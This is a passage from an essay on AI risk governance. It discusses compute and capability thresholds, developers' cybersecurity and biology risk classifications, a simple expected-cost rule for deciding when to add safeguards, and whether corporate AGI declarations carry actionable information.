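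A more basic drawback is that people fear what a model can do, and compute measures that only indirectly. A developer may find a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute. A different harness can also raise a model's scores without extra training, as it did for Astra. The Act allows for this by treating the count as a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model doesn't pose the risks in question. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. The count determines which models get attention, but someone still has to judge what they can do.

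Capability thresholds are based on the harms people fear. OpenAI classes a model as "critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to do more safety testing, then determined that Astra had reached this level. The company blocked the most advanced cyber abilities in the versions it released to customers.

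OpenAI made the judgement itself. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give agencies early access to a model, and the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the order covers. The European Commission can evaluate a model once it is on the market. Constantin concludes that neither government cleared Astra for release and that OpenAI's own classification remained the binding one.

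Biology is harder to judge. In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical risk, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers help with known kinds. Testers have to infer how much a model would help someone make a new weapon from safer tasks that need some of the same skills, because they can't responsibly ask people to try making one.

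Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that tests like these would catch a step change in advance. He could be right about both, because a test may correctly show that a finished model is below the threshold and still reveal very little about how much more capable the next one will be.

It is unclear whether to expect such a jump. Broad indices of capability have mostly risen at a fairly steady pace, which counts against sudden leaps. But particular abilities can rise much faster, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did when Astra came out, and help with new weapons might depend on a few such abilities. Compute thresholds at least provide a warning before training begins, though they can't show which abilities it will produce.

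### Acting before anyone is sure

Microsoft and OpenAI could replace AGI with a date because they cared about money. A company worried about weapons can't use a date, because the danger depends on what its model can do. It can't always wait until it is certain, but it can make a reasonable decision without certainty.

Suppose that p is the probability that a model is dangerous without extra safeguards. Let C be the cost of adding them needlessly, and L the loss if the model is dangerous and nobody adds them. In the simplest case the costs are:

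| | The model is dangerous | The model isn't dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 0 | C |
| Don't add them | L | 0 |

The average cost of adding the safeguards is (1 − p)C, and the average cost of not adding them is pL. The company should therefore act when

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so it should act when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose C, the loss from adding unneeded safeguards, is 1 and L, the loss from lacking needed ones, is 9. The company should then add safeguards when the probability of danger is above 1/10, or 10%. At 20%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 without safeguards and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 with them. A company that waits until danger is more likely than not treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

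In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold that required them. It hadn't established that the model had done so.

The formula assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only half of the loss, L in the formula becomes 4.5, and the company should act when the probability is above 1/5.5, or about 18%. The less effective a safeguard is, the stronger the evidence people need before using it.

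Setting L so high that any suspicion justifies any precaution would be a mistake. With C at 1 and L at 999, the company should act whenever the probability exceeds 0.1%, and nobody can estimate the risk from a new model that precisely. Acting may also do a lot of harm, since some people will be worse off if a company holds back a model that would have helped doctors or repaired insecure software. If a few weeks of testing would greatly improve the estimate, a temporary restriction may be better than either release or a permanent ban.

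People can agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do, because C and L depend on whose costs and losses are counted. Suppose the company pays the full cost of needless safeguards but would suffer only a ninth of the loss, and the public would suffer the rest. For the company, C and L are both 1, so it would act only if the probability were above 50%. For everyone together, the threshold is still 10%. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer, even if its testers are honest and skilled.

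The rule also shows how to respond to Mowshowitz's doubts. Suppose that serious danger begins at 100 on some scale and that the current model is at 85. If the next model has an 80% chance of gaining 5 points and a 20% chance of gaining 20, it has a 20% chance of crossing the line. That is above 10%, so the developer should have the stronger safeguards ready before training the next model, even though the current one passed its tests.

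In all these calculations, p is the probability of a particular danger, not the probability that a model is AGI. A model could help someone make a weapon without meeting any definition of AGI, and one that matched a well-educated adult at everything might know too little biology to help much.

### Does a declaration tell anyone what to do?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company's declaration that it has built AGI isn't actionable, because it doesn't help businesses plan or governments decide which safety measures they need.

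The Microsoft–OpenAI contract is an exception. Until April 2026, an AGI declaration verified by the panel would have stopped large payments, but only because the two companies had agreed that it should. The contract therefore doesn't show that businesses or governments outside it would have had reason to change their plans.

Forrester disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. It advises clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", and says this should change the topic of their next planning meeting. A striking label may well get managers to pay attention to something they had been ignoring, but a manager who already knew what Astra could do learns nothing from it, because Astra has the same abilities under either name.

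Investors could act on Huang's declaration when markets reopened on September 8 after a holiday weekend. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst, noted that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained. He thought this was because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, which could matter to investors whether or not Astra was AGI.

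The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better indicator than share prices. As a rule of thumb, he expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add about one point to real rates. If investors believed AI would soon make the economy grow by 10% a year, real rates should be close to 10%. They were far lower, and Astra hardly changed them.

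Halperin also cited a finding by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term yields on American government bonds have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. He reads this as a sign that the releases disappointed investors. Fear could also explain the fall, because frightened investors buy government bonds, which pushes yields down, and Halperin mentions that AI risks might lead them to do so. Interest rates reflect expected growth, not AGI as such. The muted reaction is modest support for Narayanan and Kapoor, since people with a lot of money at stake didn't treat the announcement as important news.

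OpenAI's two statements about Astra support them more strongly. Brockman's remarks about AGI did not change who could use the model or for what. But OpenAI restricted some of the model's abilities because it found that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and that finding also gave everyone else a reason to fix their software.

A declaration can still be evidence, so "not actionable" is slightly too strong. Suppose a hospital thinks there is an 8% chance that a new model can break into its systems, and would start emergency repairs at 10%. Huang had a commercial reason to announce AGI whatever the model could do, so his post might be only 1.1 times as likely if the model can break in as if it can't. By Bayes's theorem, the estimate should rise from 8% to about 8.7%, which is still below the hospital's threshold. OpenAI's statement about cybersecurity is more specific, and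 the company also delayed its own product. If that statement is five times as likely when the model can break in as when it can't, the estimate should rise from 8% to about 30%, and the hospital should start repairs.
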